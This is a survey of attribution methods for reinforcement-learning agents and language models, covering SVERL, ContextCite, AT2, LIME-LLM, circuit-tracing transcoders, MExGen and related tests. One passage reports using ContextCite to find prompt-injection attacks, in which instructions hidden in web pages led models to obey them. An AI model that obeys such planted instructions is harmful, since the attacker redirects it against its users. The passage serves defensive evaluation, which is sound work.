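A feature of the state can affect an agent's actions, its performance, or the performance an observer expects from it. Beechey and colleagues argue that earlier uses of Shapley values in reinforcement learning often confused these three effects. Their framework, SVERL, keeps the Shapley formula and uses a separate characteristic function for each effect. In each function, $C$ is the set of features whose values are known in state $s$.

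For behaviour, the target function is the probability of one action $a$:

$$\tilde\pi_s^a(C) = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi(S,a) \mid S_C = s_C\big]$$

This is the average probability of the action over all the states that share the known features, weighted by how often the agent visits them. Beechey and colleagues prove that, among all functions that use only those features, it imitates the policy with the lowest mean squared error. Each value of the characteristic function is therefore the output of a surrogate that uses only the known features.

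Explaining the probability of a specific action avoids a problem in the SILVER and ReShap papers, whose formula for deterministic policies averages the actions. Averaging works for two actions coded as −1 and 1, but with nine numbered actions, renumbering them would change the Shapley values even if the agent played the same way.

For outcomes, the target function is the return the agent actually earns:

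$$\tilde v_s(C) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[G \mid s\big]$$

Here $G$ is the return from state $s$ onwards. The policy $\mu$ uses the restricted imitation $\tilde\pi_s(C)$ whenever the agent is in state $s$ and the original policy everywhere else. A feature gets credit only if hiding it in this state would change the agent's action in a way that changes the return.

For predictions, the target function is an estimate $\hat v$ of the state value, which may come from the agent or from an observer:

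$$\hat v_s(C) = \mathbb{E}\big[\hat v(S) \mid S_C = s_C\big]$$

Hiding a feature now affects only the forecast, and the agent plays as usual.

The example of the car and the road signs shows how much the choice matters. The car visits the two junctions equally often, and either direction or distance alone is enough to tell them apart. The table gives the characteristic function for each question. For behaviour, the action is the turn the car actually makes.

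| Junction | Question | Neither known | Direction only | Distance only | Both known | Value of direction | Value of distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Behaviour | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| First | Outcome | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| First | Prediction | 8.5 | 8 | 8 | 8 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Second | Behaviour | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Second | Outcome | 4 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
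| Second | Prediction | 8.5 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

At the first junction, the value of the sign's direction is positive, zero or negative, depending on what is being explained. The direction raises the probability of turning right from 0.5 to 1, although the direction and the distance share the credit for that increase. The direction has no effect on the return, because both turns lead to routes of the same length. It lowers the forecast from 8.5 to 8, because a sign pointing right means the car is still at the first junction.

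At the second junction, a car that couldn't see the sign would turn the wrong way half the time and earn (9 − 1)/2 = 4 on average. Both features therefore get credit for the outcome.

The car follows the arrow and ignores the distance, but the behaviour rows give both features equal credit, the familiar drawback of conditional averaging. Marginal averaging would give direction 0.5 and distance 0, which better describes how this car decides.

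Beechey and colleagues allow either version but prefer the conditional one, because the marginal version would query the policy on impossible signs, such as one that points right at 2 miles. They add that neural networks tend to use every feature to some extent, so a completely unused feature is rare.

The difference between explaining outcomes and explaining predictions is clearer in noughts and crosses. In one position, an agent playing against a perfect opponent has to block a line or lose. The opponent's two marks in that line get the highest attributions for the outcome, because an agent that couldn't see them might fail to block. Every square gets zero attribution for the prediction, because the agent always blocks and every game ends in a draw, so no square helps to forecast the result. An analyst who read SHAP values for this agent's value estimates as an explanation of its success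 would conclude that no square mattered.

The sign of an attribution can also change within a single move, depending on what is being explained. In a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, the secret code has two letters, each A or B. The agent guesses AA and learns that one letter is correct, which leaves AB and BA. This clue has a large positive attribution for the agent's next guess and for the return, because it narrows the search. Its attribution for the prediction is large and negative, because a clue of zero would have left only BB and a certain win on the next turn.

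Outcome explanations take the most computation of the three, because they require working out or simulating how the game continues after each change in behaviour. Beechey and colleagues used a 4 × 4 game of Minesweeper to show roughly how far exact calculation can go. The game has about 175,000 positions, and its 16 squares give 65,536 sets of known features for each one. In both positions they explain, one opened square gets the highest attribution for behaviour and for outcome, because its number is the only clue that locates the second mine.

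## Text generation when the model's probabilities are available

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software picks one token and adds it to the input for the next step. An early choice therefore affects everything after it, as a game-playing agent's move does. If an analyst deletes a sentence from an article and asks for a new summary, the new summary may differ from the old one from the second word onwards, and there is no obvious way to measure the difference with a single number.

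An analyst who can see the model's probabilities can avoid this problem by keeping the original response and asking how probable the model finds it. The probability of the whole response $R$, given a context $C$ and a query $Q$, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$p(R \mid C, Q) = \prod_{i} p(r_i \mid C, Q, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1})$$

If a model assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 to the three tokens of a reply, the probability of the whole reply is their product, 0.36. Deleting a sentence from the context changes this probability, and a surrogate can predict the change just as it would for a classifier's score.

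### ContextCite

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *CONTEXTCITE*, used this target function to find which parts of a context led a model to make a statement. The context might be an article to summarise or web pages that a search tool retrieved. Their method has five steps.

1. Generate a response and split the context into $d$ sources, usually sentences.
2. Draw a random list $v$ of ones and zeros, which keeps each sentence with probability one half.
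3. Delete the sentences marked 0 and compute $f(v)$, the probability of the original response given what remains.
4. Convert $f(v)$ to its logit, and repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are $n$ results.
5. Fit a linear surrogate with Lasso, which sets most coefficients to zero:

$$\ln\frac{f(v)}{1-f(v)} \approx b + \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i v_i$$

The coefficient $w_i$ is the attribution of sentence $i$. The logit suits a linear surrogate because it can take any value, as a sum of coefficients can, while a probability must stay between 0 and 1. For an improbable response, the logit nearly equals the log probability (−6.907 against −6.908 when the probability is 0.001).

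To explain one statement within a longer response, the analyst uses the probability of that statement given the context, the query and the response up to that point. The analyst can reuse the same altered contexts for every statement, so explaining a second one takes very little extra computation.

ContextCite resembles LIME, but it gives equal weight to every altered copy of the context, and the copies are missing half their sentences on average. Kernel SHAP gives most weight to copies that keep nearly all or nearly none of the sentences. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared the two weightings, equal weighting identified more influential sentences, especially with few copies.

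### Why 32 copies can be enough for 98 sentences

In one example, Llama-3-8B, a language model from Meta, wrote about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences. ContextCite needed only 32 altered contexts to fit its surrogate. Two sentences mattered, and the logits fell into four clusters depending on which of them remained in the context. Deleting both lowered the logit by about as much as the two separate deletions combined.

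Ordinary least squares would fail here because, with 99 unknowns (98 coefficients and an intercept) and only 32 equations, infinitely many surrogates fit perfectly. Lasso selects one that uses few sentences. Each influential sentence was present in a random half of the 32 contexts, and the logit rises and falls with its presence. An irrelevant sentence could match that pattern only by chance.

A longer context creates more chances for such a coincidence, but the number of copies needed grows slowly with the number of sentences, $d$. It is roughly proportional to $k \ln d$, where $k$ is the number of sentences that matter. Doubling the context from 98 sentences to 196 raises the number of copies needed by only about 15% if $k$ stays the same, whereas doubling $k$ roughly doubles it.

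The method therefore depends on $k$ being small. Cohen-Wang and colleagues checked this for news summaries and question answering by deleting sentences one at a time and counting those that changed a statement's probability by at least a factor of two. The count was often small, even in long contexts. But the count leaves out any fact that the context states twice, because deleting either sentence alone makes little difference.

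Attributing a statement to single words is harder than attributing it to sentences, because the statement may depend on many words and words interact more strongly. On DROP, a set of questions about short passages, word-level attributions predicted the effects of deletions less well than sentence-level attributions did on other datasets.

### Two measures of accuracy

Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluated attributions in two ways. The top-$k$ log-probability drop measures what happens when the $k$ sentences with the highest attributions disappear:

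$$\text{drop}_k = \ln p(R \mid C, Q) - \ln p(R \mid C_{\setminus k}, Q)$$

where $C_{\setminus k}$ is the context without them. If the response's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.005, the drop is $\ln 100$, or 4.6. A larger drop means that the method found more influential sentences.

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests the whole list of attributions. The analyst deletes random sets of sentences, predicts each result by adding up the attributions of the sentences that remain, and computes the rank correlation $\rho$ between predictions and actual probabilities:

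$$\mathrm{LDS} = \rho\Big(\{f(v_j)\}_j,\ \big\{\textstyle\sum_i w_i v_{ji}\big\}_j\Big)$$

A score of 1 means the surrogate puts all the deletions in the right order. Because only the order counts, a surrogate that overestimated every effect tenfold could still score 1.

The main comparisons covered up to 1,000 examples from each of four datasets.

| Dataset | Task | Average sentences | Most sentences | Models |
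|---|---|---|---|---|
| TyDi QA | Questions about one Wikipedia article | 165.8 | 872 | Llama-3-8B, Phi-3-mini, Mistral-7B |
| HotpotQA | Questions that require several documents | 42.0 | 94 | The same three and Llama-3-70B |
| CNN DailyMail | News summaries | 32.4 | 172 | The same three and Llama-3-70B |
| MS MARCO | Search-engine questions | 36.0 | 95 | Llama-3-8B, Phi-3-mini, Mistral-7B |

With 32 copies, ContextCite matched or beat every other method on both measures, for each dataset and model. The other methods scored a sentence by deleting only that sentence, by the model's attention to it, by the size of the gradient, or by its similarity in meaning to the statement. Attention came close to ContextCite for Llama-3-8B but did poorly for Phi-3-mini, so an engineer would have to test it before relying on it for a new model. Using up to 256 copies improved ContextCite further.

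The LDS favors ContextCite because it deletes sentences in the same random way as the fitting procedure. The top-$k$ drop is more independent evidence because it removes at most five sentences. It therefore tests the surrogate on nearly complete contexts, although the surrogate was fitted to contexts with about half their sentences removed.

### When two sentences carry the same fact

A linear surrogate assumes that each sentence adds the same amount whatever else is in the context. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect this assumption to fail when several sources contain the same information. Suppose two sentences both give the date of a meeting, and the model states the date with a probability of 0.9 if the context includes at least one of them and 0.1 if it includes neither. Fitting the logits by least squares, without a penalty, gives an intercept of −1.1 and a coefficient of 2.2 for each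 sentence.

| Sentences kept | Actual probability | Surrogate's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Only the first | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Only the second | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The surrogate is wrong on every row. It predicts that deleting one sentence will do noticeable damage, when in fact it does none, and it underestimates the effect of deleting both. However, it does give both sentences credit.

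The credit also disappears when ten sentences repeat the date. A random copy omits all ten with a probability of 1 in 1,024, so there is a 97% chance that each of 32 copies keeps at least one. In that case the response's probability never changes, and all ten attributions are zero even though the statement depends entirely on those sentences. Kernel SHAP would detect this because it always includes the empty context, and exact Shapley values would give each sentence a tenth of the total effect. A ContextCite user could also detect the problem with one more run that deletes the whole context.

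### The probability of these exact words

ContextCite explains why the model was likely to produce a particular string of words. Suppose the response is "The meeting is on Tuesday", and deleting a sentence lowers its probability from 0.6 to 0.01. The model might now say "It's on Tuesday", or "It's on Thursday", or that it doesn't know. The target function has the same value in all three cases, though the model still gives the right day only in the first. A sentence can therefore get a high attribution for supplying the wording of a claim that the model would have made anyway. To find out what the model would have said instead, an analyst has to generate new text and compare its meaning with that of the original response.

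Holding the earlier part of the response fixed can also hide a source's influence. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a response that says a man was born in 1990 and then that he is 34. The context sentence with his birth year gets credit for the first statement but perhaps none for the second, because the model can calculate his age from the birth year it has just written.

### Causes and supporting evidence

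A citation normally points to a source that supports a claim. ContextCite looks for sources that caused the model to generate the claim, and these can differ from the sources that support it. If a model misinterprets a sentence in the context and states something false as a result, that sentence caused the statement, but nothing in the context supports it. A sentence in the context may also support a response without having affected it, if the model had already learned the fact in training.

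A low attribution can therefore be hard to interpret. When Llama-3-8B was given an article about Sir Robert Askin and asked which party he represented, it correctly named the Liberal Party of Australia. The highest attribution for any sentence in the article was only 0.04, compared with 34.3 for the top sentence behind one statement in a news summary. The model may have already learned the answer in training, or the article may mention his party so often that no random deletion removed every mention.

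In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides an instruction in a web page and the model obeys it. Researchers know what caused the response, so they can test whether an explanation identifies it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that ContextCite ranked the injected text first in 90% of 20 handwritten attacks on Phi-3-mini, 85% of 22 computer-optimised attacks on the same model, and 90 of 91 attacks on Llama-3-8B. Some of the misses came from attacks that barely changed the response. For example, one instruction made the model mention the wrong variety of pool in an answer about a Japanese player, but most of the answer still came from the genuine article.

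Another miss was probably a faithful explanation, but it counted as a failure because it didn't point to the planted attack. Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an article about Tupper Lake, New York, and ContextCite attributed the refusal to a sentence about a protester who set himself on fire. The model also refused when the researchers removed the attack.

Knowing which sources led to a statement can also help to check it. Llama-3-8B assessed the correctness of its own answers more accurately when given only the sources with the highest attributions than when given the whole context. This suggests the attributions are useful, but passages selected only for relevance might help in the same way.

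### Learning which attention to trust

ContextCite's 32 runs make an explanation about 32 times as expensive as the response itself, although the runs can take place in parallel. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, reduced this cost by using numbers that the model computes anyway. A language model has hundreds of attention heads, each with its own set of weights on the preceding tokens. Averaging all the heads gives unreliable attributions, but some heads track the relevant text much better than others. Their method, AT2, learns how much to rely on each one:

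$$w_i = \sum_{\ell, h} \theta_{\ell h}\, A_{\ell h}(s_i)$$

Here $A_{\ell h}(s_i)$ is the attention from head $h$ in layer $\ell$ to source $s_i$ while the model generates the statement, and $\theta_{\ell h}$ is the coefficient for that head. The researchers learned the coefficients by hiding random parts of the input 32 times in each of 2,000 training examples and fitting the surrogate's predictions to the resulting logits.

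Training AT2 takes about 64,000 runs of the model. After that, explaining a new response takes less than half the time of a single run. AT2 requires less total computation than fitting a separate surrogate to 32 copies for each response once there are more than about 2,000 responses to explain.

On Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, AT2 was about as accurate, by both the top-$k$ drop and the LDS, as surrogates fitted to each example with many copies. It also beat gradients and average attention. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself. Results were similar when the researchers traced the answers of a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, back to its intermediate reasoning.

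These results are averages. AT2 doesn't run the model on altered copies of a new input, so a user has no measure of fidelity for a particular response. Its attributions also miss interactions between tokens. In addition, attention reflects the other tokens the model could have generated. If "cat" has a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, the model probably attends to evidence for both, and an explanation of "cat" may wrongly include the evidence for "dog".

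### Deleting text or rewriting it

Deleting a sentence can change what its neighbours mean. Cohen-Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a context of three sentences: John lives in Boston, Charlie lives in New York, and he sometimes visits San Francisco. Without the second sentence, "he" refers to John, which makes the third a false claim about him. The surrogate then attributes the effects of that false claim to the sentence about Charlie. Deleting single words does more damage, because it often leaves text that nobody would write.

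*LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, January 2026) replaces words instead of deleting them. It chooses which words to hide, keeps the others unchanged, and has a language model fill the gaps with fluent text. It produces 20 versions, half with filler meant to preserve the classifier's decision and half with filler meant to reverse it. A linear surrogate then relates the classifier's output to which original words remain.

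The tests used BERT classifiers for sentiment, toxic language and grammatical errors, with 50 texts for each. The score is an AUC that measures how well an explanation ranks the words human annotators considered important ahead of the other words, so random rankings average 0.5. LLiMe, an earlier method, lets a language model paraphrase the text freely.

| Method | Sentiment | Toxic language | Grammar |
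|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, deleting words | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

These scores measure agreement with people, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

LIME's results also look suspicious, because on two datasets it does much worse than chance. If broken text merely added noise, LIME should score about 0.5. Reversing its rankings on those two datasets would give 0.664 and 0.745, higher than LIME-LLM's scores. LIME may have explained the same class every time. The toxic-language test contained only toxic texts and the grammar test only faulty sentences, so explaining the opposite class would reverse the rankings. The sentiment test was balanced, so the scores would average out to about 0.5, as LIME's did. This explanation is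 a guess, but until someone rules it out, the large improvements over LIME are weak evidence for rewriting.

Rewriting the text also changes what the explanation measures. Suppose a review gets a positive score of 0.9 with the word "great", 0.5 with the word deleted, 0.88 with "superb" and 0.1 with "terrible". The effect of "great" is then 0.4 compared with deletion, 0.02 compared with "superb" and 0.8 compared with "terrible". The replacement word is thus another reference value, and in LIME-LLM a second language model chooses it. Using GPT-4.1 instead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as that model lowered LIME-LLM's sentiment score from 0.681 to 0.578.

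Mihaila and colleagues haven't tested their method on models that generate text. For ContextCite's purpose, deleting a passage is more realistic than deleting a single word, because a search tool might fail to retrieve a passage. Replacing "The meeting is on Tuesday" with a fluent sentence about Thursday would measure the effect of contrary information rather than whether the model needed the original.

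### Replacing parts of the model

The surrogates described so far imitate a model's outputs, but researchers have also built surrogates for a model's internal computation. In each layer of a language model, attention moves information between tokens, and a small network called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token separately. The neurons in an MLP are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to many unrelated things.

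At Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained a substitute for the MLPs called a cross-layer transcoder. It contains millions of units called features, of which only a few are active on any token. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. The transcoder reconstructs the output of the MLP in layer $\ell$ as

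$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W^{\ell' \to \ell} a^{\ell'}$$

where $a^{\ell'}$ is the list of feature activities in layer $\ell'$ and $W^{\ell' \to \ell}$ converts them into a contribution to layer $\ell$. A feature can therefore affect its own layer and every later one. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty that keeps most features inactive.

Replacing all the MLP outputs with these reconstructions gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer research model, the best version had 10 million features, about 88 of them active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of 11.5%. Its most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The researchers kept only prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the match rate on ordinary text could be quite different. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a larger model,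 a transcoder with 30 million features had an error of 21.7%.

A replacement model that often gives a different answer is a poor basis for explaining a particular response. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local version for each prompt. As Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* explains, the full replacement model uses the reconstructions alone, while the local one adds back the reconstruction error:

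$$y^{\ell} = \hat{y}^{\ell} + e^{\ell}$$

The local version also fixes the attention patterns at the values they had on that prompt. Its outputs then match the original model's exactly, but this match is guaranteed, so it doesn't measure the transcoder's quality. Even a transcoder that always returned zero would produce a match, because the error term $e^{\ell}$ would supply the entire output.

A more informative measure is how much of the explanation passes through features. Ameisen and colleagues draw a graph of influences from the prompt to the output, with error terms as unexplained sources. In one example graph, 61% of the influence on the output came from the words of the prompt and the rest from error terms. With a transcoder trained separately for each layer, the figure was 37% on the same prompt. When the researchers tried a disguised request for malware, which Claude refused, almost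 everything in the graph at the disguised words was an error term, and they couldn't trace the cause of the refusal.

Fixing the attention patterns also means the graph doesn't explain why the model attends where it does. When a multiple-choice question asked what year the Second World War ended, Claude chose B, which was 1945. The graph showed that information from option B led to the answer, but not why the model attended to B rather than the other options, which is what a reader would want explained.

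### Why matching outputs doesn't show matching computation

Even a transcoder with no error can misrepresent the computation. *Cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, demonstrates this with a hand-designed network. The network takes four inputs, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, each +1 or −1, and computes whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ differs from $d$. Its first layer compares the inputs within each pair, and its second checks whether both comparisons found a difference.

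The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced the output of both layers perfectly, but none of its second-layer features was ever active. Its first-layer features detected the four input combinations for which the answer is yes and wrote the final answer directly. Cutting the connection between the real network's two layers stops it from computing the answer, so the transcoder would mislead an analyst into concluding that the network looks up the answer in one step.

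The training penalty encourages this shortcut. Each active feature adds to the penalty according to the combined size of everything it writes. If a feature writes with strength 1 to two layers, the combined size is $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.4, whereas two separate features would have a total size of 2. One early feature that writes to both layers therefore adds a smaller penalty than an early feature and a late one.

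The evidence from real language models is indirect, since nobody knows their true circuits. In a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. Single-layer transcoders, which write only to their own layer, did not show this imbalance. For Google's Gemma 2, a cross-layer transcoder attributed nearly all of the output to the first two layers, while single-layer transcoders spread it evenly. However, the two kinds of Gemma transcoder came from different research groups, so other differences in training may have contributed.

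Changing a feature and observing the effect is a better test than comparing outputs. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in the original model and the local replacement model. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction), but the discrepancies grew considerably over later layers. In their case studies, suppressing or strengthening groups of features usually had the expected effect. Those tests were coarse, because the researchers often tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect.

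A commenter on the LessWrong post argued that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs. One of the researchers replied that even if a circuit agreed with the model on every input, that would not establish how the model works. The commenter's standard is enough for someone who only wants to predict responses, but someone who wants to disable one step of a computation needs to know that the step exists.

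## Text generation when only the text is returned

Many companies sell access to a language model through an interface that returns an answer but no probabilities. An analyst who deletes a sentence from the prompt gets only a second text, but LIME and Shapley values require a number, so the analyst needs a scalarizer to convert the text into one. Scoring each new answer 1 if it matches the original exactly and 0 otherwise would rarely help, because most changes to a prompt alter at least one word in a long answer, so nearly every score would be 0. The scalarizer has to give partial credit, and choosing one means deciding which differences between answers matter.

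### Four ways to score a new answer

Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, built a framework called MExGen that works with different scalarizers. Four main ones need only text, and each compares the new answer with the original:

- Embedding similarity: a separate model turns each answer into a vector, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the vectors.
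- BERTScore: a language model gives every token a vector that depends on its context. The score reflects how closely the tokens of one answer match those of the other.
- BARTScore: a second language model reads the new answer, and the score is the average log probability it then gives to the tokens of the original.
- Entailment: a model trained to judge whether one text follows from another estimates the log-odds that the new answer follows from the original. It can also check the reverse direction.

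When a model's probabilities are available, MExGen can instead use the average log probability of the original answer's tokens, much as ContextCite uses the response's probability. This score can detect changes that the text-only scores miss. Suppose deleting a sentence lowers the original answer's probability from 0.9 to 0.6. If the software always picks the most likely answer, the text stays the same, and all four text-only scalarizers measure no effect.

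### How the scalarizer changes the explanation

Suppose a user asks a model whether a bridge is closed on Monday. In the same prompt, the user includes one sentence saying that engineers must shut the bridge that day to inspect it, and another telling the model to begin its answer with "The bridge is". The model answers, "The bridge is closed on Monday."

Without the inspection sentence, the answer becomes "The bridge is not closed on Monday". Without the wording instruction, it becomes "No traffic may cross on Monday". The table shows each answer's word overlap with the original (the F1 score for shared words) and the probability that it follows from the original (entailment). The entailment probabilities are illustrative. Each effect is 1 minus the score, because the original scores 1 against itself.

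| Sentence deleted | New answer | Word overlap | Effect by overlap | Entailment | Effect by entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | The bridge is not closed on Monday | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Wording instruction | No traffic may cross on Monday | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The wording instruction matters more than eight times as much as the inspection when measured by word overlap, but the inspection matters about ten times as much as the instruction when measured by entailment. Both results describe the model correctly, since the instruction determined most of the words and the inspection determined the fact. A driver wants the explanation based on entailment, while an engineer checking whether the model follows formatting instructions wants the one based on word overlap.

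The direction of entailment also matters. A closed bridge implies that no traffic may cross, but a ban on traffic doesn't imply that the bridge is closed, since a race could be using it. If the probability of this reverse entailment were 0.4, the geometric mean of the two directions would be 0.6, and the instruction's effect would rise from 0.10 to 0.40.

BERTScore and embedding similarity are subtler than counting shared words, but they can still miss a negation, because adding "not" to an answer leaves nearly every other token with a close match. An analyst should test them on a few negated answers before relying on them.

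### Splitting the prompt and limiting the cost

MExGen first attributes the output to sentences in the input, then splits the most influential ones. For summaries, Monteiro Paes and colleagues split up to three sentences along grammatical boundaries into phrases of at most ten tokens. For question answering, they split only the top sentence, into single words. This avoids many runs of the model, but if two phrases in a sentence have opposite effects, the sentence may get a low score and never be split.

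They also limited computation by using versions of LIME and Shapley values in which the number of runs is proportional to the number of parts. C-LIME, their variant of LIME, makes ten altered prompts per part and usually removes at most three parts at a time, so the altered prompts stay close to the original. ContextCite removes about half the context.

L-SHAP, which other researchers had proposed earlier, considers only a part's neighbours. Its attribution for part $s$ is

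$$\xi_s = \sum_{A} \frac{S(x^{(A)}) - S(x^{(A \cup \{s\})})}{Z_{|A|}}$$

where $A$ is a set of nearby parts, $x^{(A)}$ is the prompt without them, $S$ is the scalarizer's score for the resulting answer, and $Z_{|A|}$ is the number of sets of that size. In the experiments, $A$ contained at most two parts from the two positions on either side of $s$, which gives 11 sets.

Both shortcuts, L-SHAP and C-LIME, can miss repeated facts. If the second and twelfth of 20 sentences give the same date, L-SHAP never removes both at once, so each can get an attribution of zero. C-LIME can remove both but rarely does, because only 18 of the 1,140 ways to remove three sentences include that pair.

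### Automated tests

The tests used XSUM and CNN/Daily Mail, two datasets of news articles to summarise, and SQuAD, a dataset of questions about short passages. The researchers had access to the probabilities from DistilBART, a small summarisation model, and Flan-T5-Large, which answered the questions. They used Flan-UL2, a larger model with 20 billion parameters, through an interface that returned only text.

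No text-only scalarizer fully reproduced the explanations based on log probability. BERTScore came closest for DistilBART on XSUM. On SQuAD, it tied with a scalarizer adapted from the SHAP library, which works much like BARTScore. The SHAP scalarizer is meant for cases where probabilities are unavailable, but its attributions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.61 with the log-probability attributions on XSUM and 0.78 on SQuAD. Agreement among the text-only scalarizers also varied by task, so an engineer can't assume that a good substitute for one model will work for another.

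To compare attribution methods, the researchers removed the highest-ranked parts of each input, up to 20% of its tokens, and measured how far the score fell. The table gives the area under the resulting curve, where higher is better. Flan-UL2's scores come from the SHAP library's scalarizer and the others from log probability, so only numbers in the same row are comparable. PartitionSHAP is the SHAP library's default method for text.

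| Dataset | Model | PartitionSHAP | Deleting one part at a time | L-SHAP | C-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM | DistilBART | 10.7 | 14.1 | 14.7 | 14.7 |
| XSUM | Flan-UL2 | 20.0 | 18.4 | 21.2 | 21.3 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | DistilBART | 9.7 | 13.2 | 14.7 | 13.5 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Flan-UL2 | 30.7 | 28.3 | 30.8 | 31.7 |
| SQuAD | Flan-T5-Large | 59.4 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 61.2 |

L-SHAP beat C-LIME for DistilBART on CNN/Daily Mail, although Monteiro Paes and colleagues write that C-LIME consistently outperformed the other methods. C-LIME's advantage over PartitionSHAP is large for DistilBART and small for the other two models. Deleting one part at a time, the method that takes the least compute, came within two points of the best result in three of the five rows of results.

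### What people preferred

The researchers also showed 88 machine-learning practitioners DistilBART's summaries of XSUM articles, with the influential text highlighted. When asked which explanation better showed how the model produced the summary, more participants chose BERTScore than log probability. The split was 54.5% to 35.2% when C-LIME produced the highlights and 60.2% to 34.1% when L-SHAP did. The rest judged the two identical.

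Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest that having access only to text may sometimes lose nothing. Their study can't establish this, because participants never saw what the model wrote with the highlighted text deleted. As they acknowledge, the study measured perceived fidelity, which is closer to plausibility.

In the comparison of attribution methods, perceived faithfulness diverged from the deletion test scores. Participants rated C-LIME as significantly more faithful than L-SHAP, but their ratings of C-LIME and PartitionSHAP did not differ significantly. On the same model and dataset, C-LIME and L-SHAP tied at 14.7 on the deletion test, while PartitionSHAP scored much worse at 10.7.

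### Asking the model for a number

For classification, an analyst can avoid comparing texts by asking the model to state a probability. In *LAMP*, Chen, Ko and colleagues (2026) also ask the model for the reasons behind its answer and a weight for each. They change the weights slightly, give them back to the model, and record the new probability. After many repetitions, they fit a linear surrogate that predicts the stated probability from the weights.

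The surrogate shows whether the model's stated probability responds consistently to its stated reasons. It doesn't show that those reasons caused the original answer, and the researchers don't claim it does. A model might classify a film review by its star rating, give the acting and the plot as its reasons, and still adjust its stated probability sensibly when told the plot matters more.

### The same prompt can give different answers

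Most systems choose tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Suppose the output is "the bridge is closed" in 80% of runs and "the bridge is open" in the other 20%, whether or not the prompt includes a particular sentence. Two runs then give different answers with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. An analyst who ran the prompt once with the sentence and once without it would see the answer change about a third of the time, even though the sentence has no effect.

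Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, propose sampling many answers from both the original prompt and an altered version. They measure how similar the original prompt's answers are to each other and to the altered prompt's answers. They shuffle the answers between the two groups many times to see how often chance alone produces as large a difference. The test detects only differences that the similarity measure picks up, so a measure based on word overlap could easily miss a change from "closed" to "not closed".

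With enough samples, such a test can also flag unimportant changes. Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, note that two prompts with the same meaning can produce statistically different answers, so they take into account a collection of prompts with similar meanings.

Randomness also affects which response to explain. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes running a model 500 times on a prompt and explaining the most frequent response. This avoids explaining an unusual response but works best for short answers, since 500 long summaries might all be different.

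The scalarizer can also add noise. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (Ye and Yoganarasimhan, 2025) used Shapley values to divide the credit for a summary among the product reviews it drew on. OpenAI's GPT-4o summarised each subset of reviews, then scored each summary from 0 to 10. Even at a temperature of 0, the setting meant to remove randomness, repeated summaries differed slightly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.982, compared with 0.734 at a temperature of 1.

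When they repeated both steps at a low temperature, differences between summaries caused about 53% of the variance in the scores, and inconsistent scoring of the same summary caused the other 47%. They averaged four scores per summary, which reduces the scoring noise but not the noise from having only one summary per subset.

### Shapley values with a random payoff

Ordinary SHAP can also give different results on repeated runs, because it draws replacement values from different background data (*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, 2026). Only the estimate varies there, whereas the characteristic function itself is random when the model samples its answer.

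Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, examined how this affects three of the Shapley axioms. The standard version runs the model again each time a subset's value is used in the formula. The cached version runs each subset once and reuses the result. The sliding-window version computes Shapley values within a few neighbouring features at a time, keeping all features outside the window present. The table also gives the approximate number of model runs for ten features, with a window of three.

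| Version | Efficiency | Symmetry | Dummy | Model runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, fresh run each time | No | Yes | Yes | 10,240 |
| Cached | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1,024 |
| Sliding window | No | No | Yes | 64 |
| Deleting one feature at a time | No | Yes | Yes | 11 |

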